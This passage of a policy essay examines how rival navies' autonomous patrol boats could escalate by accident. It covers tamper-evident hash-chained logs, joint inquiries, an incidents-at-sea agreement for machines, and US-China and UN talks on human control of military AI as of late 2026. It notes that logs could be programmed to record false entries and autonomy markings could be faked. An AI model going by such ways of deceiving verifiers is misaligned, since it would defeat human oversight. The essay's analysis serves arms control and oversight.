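The separate collector is probably the easiest feature to copy. A defence ministry could give the job to a cleared safety office outside the chain of command, with no say over promotions. The US Air Force offers a partial precedent for immunity. After a serious accident, it usually runs a safety investigation, which can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a separate legal one, whose report it can publish. But these inquiries normally follow a death or the loss of an aircraft, so a radar lock that breaks off after nineteen seconds is unlikely to prompt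 one.

When two uncrewed boats have a near miss, there is also no crew to report it. Airlines run software over flight recordings to flag events such as an approach flown too fast. A navy could similarly have its boats flag every encounter in which they got more than halfway to firing. For the southern boats, that would mean any lock longer than ten seconds.

Armed forces can't publish such reports the way NASA does, but they could share many of the lessons while giving away very little. The lesson that a line test should never use the same format as an attack warning would have helped any warning centre in 1980 and revealed almost nothing to an enemy about NORAD's sensors.

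Allies that operate the same weapon have good reason to pool these lessons, as Britain and the United States did after a Patriot missile killed a Tornado crew. They could share causes and fixes without revealing detection ranges and timings, though their suppliers would have to waive some confidentiality clauses. An ally could cheat by reading the others' reports without disclosing its own mistakes. A leak would do more damage, because a rival could learn from the near misses how to provoke a shot.

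Rivals will share far less. Horowitz and Scharre propose that governments publish how they test military AI without revealing what the weapons can do, much as the United States promotes legal reviews of weapons but keeps the individual reviews private. They warn that better testing could also make a rival's weapons more effective. But in a crisis, the southern navy would benefit somewhat if the northern boats worked properly.

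### Evidence that a rival could believe

A navy that wants to prove its boat fired by mistake needs a log that it could not have rewritten afterwards. Engineers can build one with a hash chain. A hash is a short code computed from data, and changing a single character of the data produces a different code. The boat computes each new hash from the latest log entry and the previous hash, so altering an old entry changes every hash from that point on. Every minute, the boat sends its newest hash to a neutral government. The hash does not reveal what the log contains, but after a shooting the navy can hand over the log and anyone can check it against the hashes the government holds.

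A match shows that nobody has altered the log since the deposit, but not that the log was true to begin with, because a navy could program its boats to write false entries or an intruder could feed the boats false readings. Jamming would also interrupt the deposits when they are most needed. Hash chains are common in civilian software, so the main obstacle is the navies' reluctance to open their logs. A navy could release just two minutes of a log and prove that they belong to the deposited record, but those two minutes might reveal the twenty-second rule.

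Even friendly governments with crews at the scene can fail to agree on what a ship's radar did. In December 2018 Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of locking its fire-control radar onto a Japanese patrol aircraft, and South Korea denied it. Japan proposed comparing its recording with the ship's radar data, but South Korea refused. In 2024 the two governments agreed on measures to prevent a recurrence but did not settle what had happened.

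CNAS suggests using paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts to show other navies how autonomous each craft is. Unlike a missile under a wing, autonomy can't be seen from outside, so the signal is easy to fake. A navy might mark uncrewed boats as crewed to discourage attacks on them. Many systems also switch between operating modes, and CNAS warns that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be more dangerous than no signal. Markings help to establish whose boat it was, but they give little evidence of whether anyone meant it to fire.

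A joint inquiry can go further if both governments want to avoid a war. In October 1904, a Russian fleet sailing to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. The Royal Navy prepared for war, but the two governments agreed to an international commission of five admirals, including one from each side. About four months after the shooting, the commission found that no torpedo boats had been there, and Russia paid compensation. An inquiry into two autonomous patrols would depend on logs instead of witnesses, and either navy could sabotage it by withholding its logs.

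A navy can promptly admit a malfunction without anyone else's consent. A bare denial lowered the northern analysts' estimate that the attack was deliberate only from 50% to 49%, but an admission can be much stronger evidence of an accident. Suppose the analysts think that a navy whose boat had malfunctioned would admit it within a day, open the log and offer compensation 60% of the time, while a navy that had attacked on purpose would do so only 5% of the time. Their estimate would then fall from 50% to 0.025 ÷ 0.325, or about 8%.

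The admission is persuasive only because a guilty navy would have much to lose by imitating it. An attacker could still test a rival's defences and call it an accident, but fewer people would believe a second such claim in the same month. India admitted its 2022 missile accident within two days but without an open log, and Pakistan still doubted the admission.

### Rules of the road for machines

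Horowitz and Scharre's main proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. In the 1960s the two navies' ships had often manoeuvred dangerously close to each other, and their aircraft had flown low over each other's decks. The agreement required both navies to keep clear of each other and signal their intentions, and it banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship. It did not require either side to give up weapons or explain how they worked. Officers from the two navies met every year to review incidents.

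The agreement did not stop deliberate confrontations. In February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about a right of passage. The agreement also doesn't fit uncrewed boats or aircraft. It defines a warship as having a commissioned officer in command and a crew under naval discipline, and the only aircraft it covers are manned.

A version for autonomous systems would set rules for how they behave when they meet. It could also require states to give notice before sending them into disputed areas, and set up a hotline between the armed forces. A rival can't read a boat's code but can watch what the boat does, so both sides could check compliance with a rule about behaviour. A ban on radar locks would not have prevented the northern boat's faulty first lock, but a rule that a boat must answer a lock by turning away and waiting a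 minute would have given a two-second fault time to end.

The best rules are ones that each side loses by breaking. Armies have a reason to accept surrenders, for example, because enemies who can't surrender will fight to the end. Submarine crews in the First World War had a reason to break the law on capturing merchant ships, because it required them to surface first, which exposed them to attack. That law soon gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare. An autonomous incidents agreement could fail in the same way if one side regularly lost boats by following a rule such as turning away.

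A Chinese colonel, Zhou Bo, argued in 2020 for similar measures between China and the United States, citing the 1972 agreement. The two countries have not adopted any such measure for autonomous systems. Their 1998 and 2014 agreements on military encounters have not ended their incidents at sea and in the air. A voluntary code that both navies accepted in 2014 addresses the two patrols' problem more directly. It advises commanders not to aim fire-control radar at ships they meet, but it assumes that a human commander makes that decision.

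### The position in December 2026

None of the main rules and channels tells two rival autonomous systems what to do when they meet.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it offers when two autonomous systems meet |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 (2023) | The US Department of Defense | An American weapon that can't finish an engagement as intended must stop or ask its operator |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Nobody legally; more than fifty states endorse it | A promise to be able to switch off systems that misbehave |
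| Biden-Xi statement (November 2024) | Nobody legally | Nothing unless nuclear weapons are involved |
| US-China AI incident channel (September 2026) | China and the United States, on terms still unclear | Possibly a way to send a warning or an explanation |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 128 member states | No rules on autonomous weapons yet |

The directive comes closest, since its rule about stopping resembles a cap on automatic replies. But a weapon that answers each jamming burst with another, as instructed, may never detect that anything has gone wrong, and the directive can't bind the other side. The White House's 90-day deadline for updating the directive had not yet passed when Just Security wrote about it on 24 July, so it expired in October at the latest. The 2023 version still appears to be in force.

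Other American policy points towards more automation. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The new text envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", so people would supervise the AI's actions (on the loop) instead of approving them first (in the loop). A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the new command for autonomous forces is due to start operating by 1 October 2027.

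The United States launched the Political Declaration in 2023, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it. An early draft called for human control of nuclear decisions, but the final version dropped this. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this does not cover smaller encounters, such as two patrol boats jamming each other.

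American officials announced plans for the incident channel before Donald Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to set up the channel and hold an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly if one of its own models is involved in something serious. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports. It is also unclear whether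 a clash between armed boats would count as an AI incident.

A separate military channel may suit such a clash better. At the September summit, China and the US also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A working group of defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but the Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement, UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports. China had suspended an earlier hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. If one side can cut off a hotline when relations worsen, it may be unavailable in the crises it is meant for.

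After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decisions made by AI, and that no "major military operation" should start without a person (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The second version is much narrower and probably wouldn't cover a warning burst between uncrewed boats. Chinese state media gave Xi's position in more general terms, that AI should always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The two leaders are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs are expected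 to be a main topic. No date for the next AI dialogue seems to be public.

The widest talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any state can block a proposal. Before the review conference in November 2026, government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The conference gave the experts until 2028 to draft an instrument and recommend its legal status.

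These talks are mainly about protecting civilians and keeping people responsible for attacks. A ban on unpredictable weapons, which the Red Cross wants, could reduce faulty first moves, but it would not cover two boats that are each predictable alone and escalate only when they meet.

States that want a binding treaty could negotiate it in a forum that doesn't require consensus, as others did over landmines in the 1990s. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that 163 states backed a call at the UN General Assembly in October for negotiations on an instrument. But if the main military powers stayed out of a treaty, their patrols could still meet under whatever rules each power had programmed.
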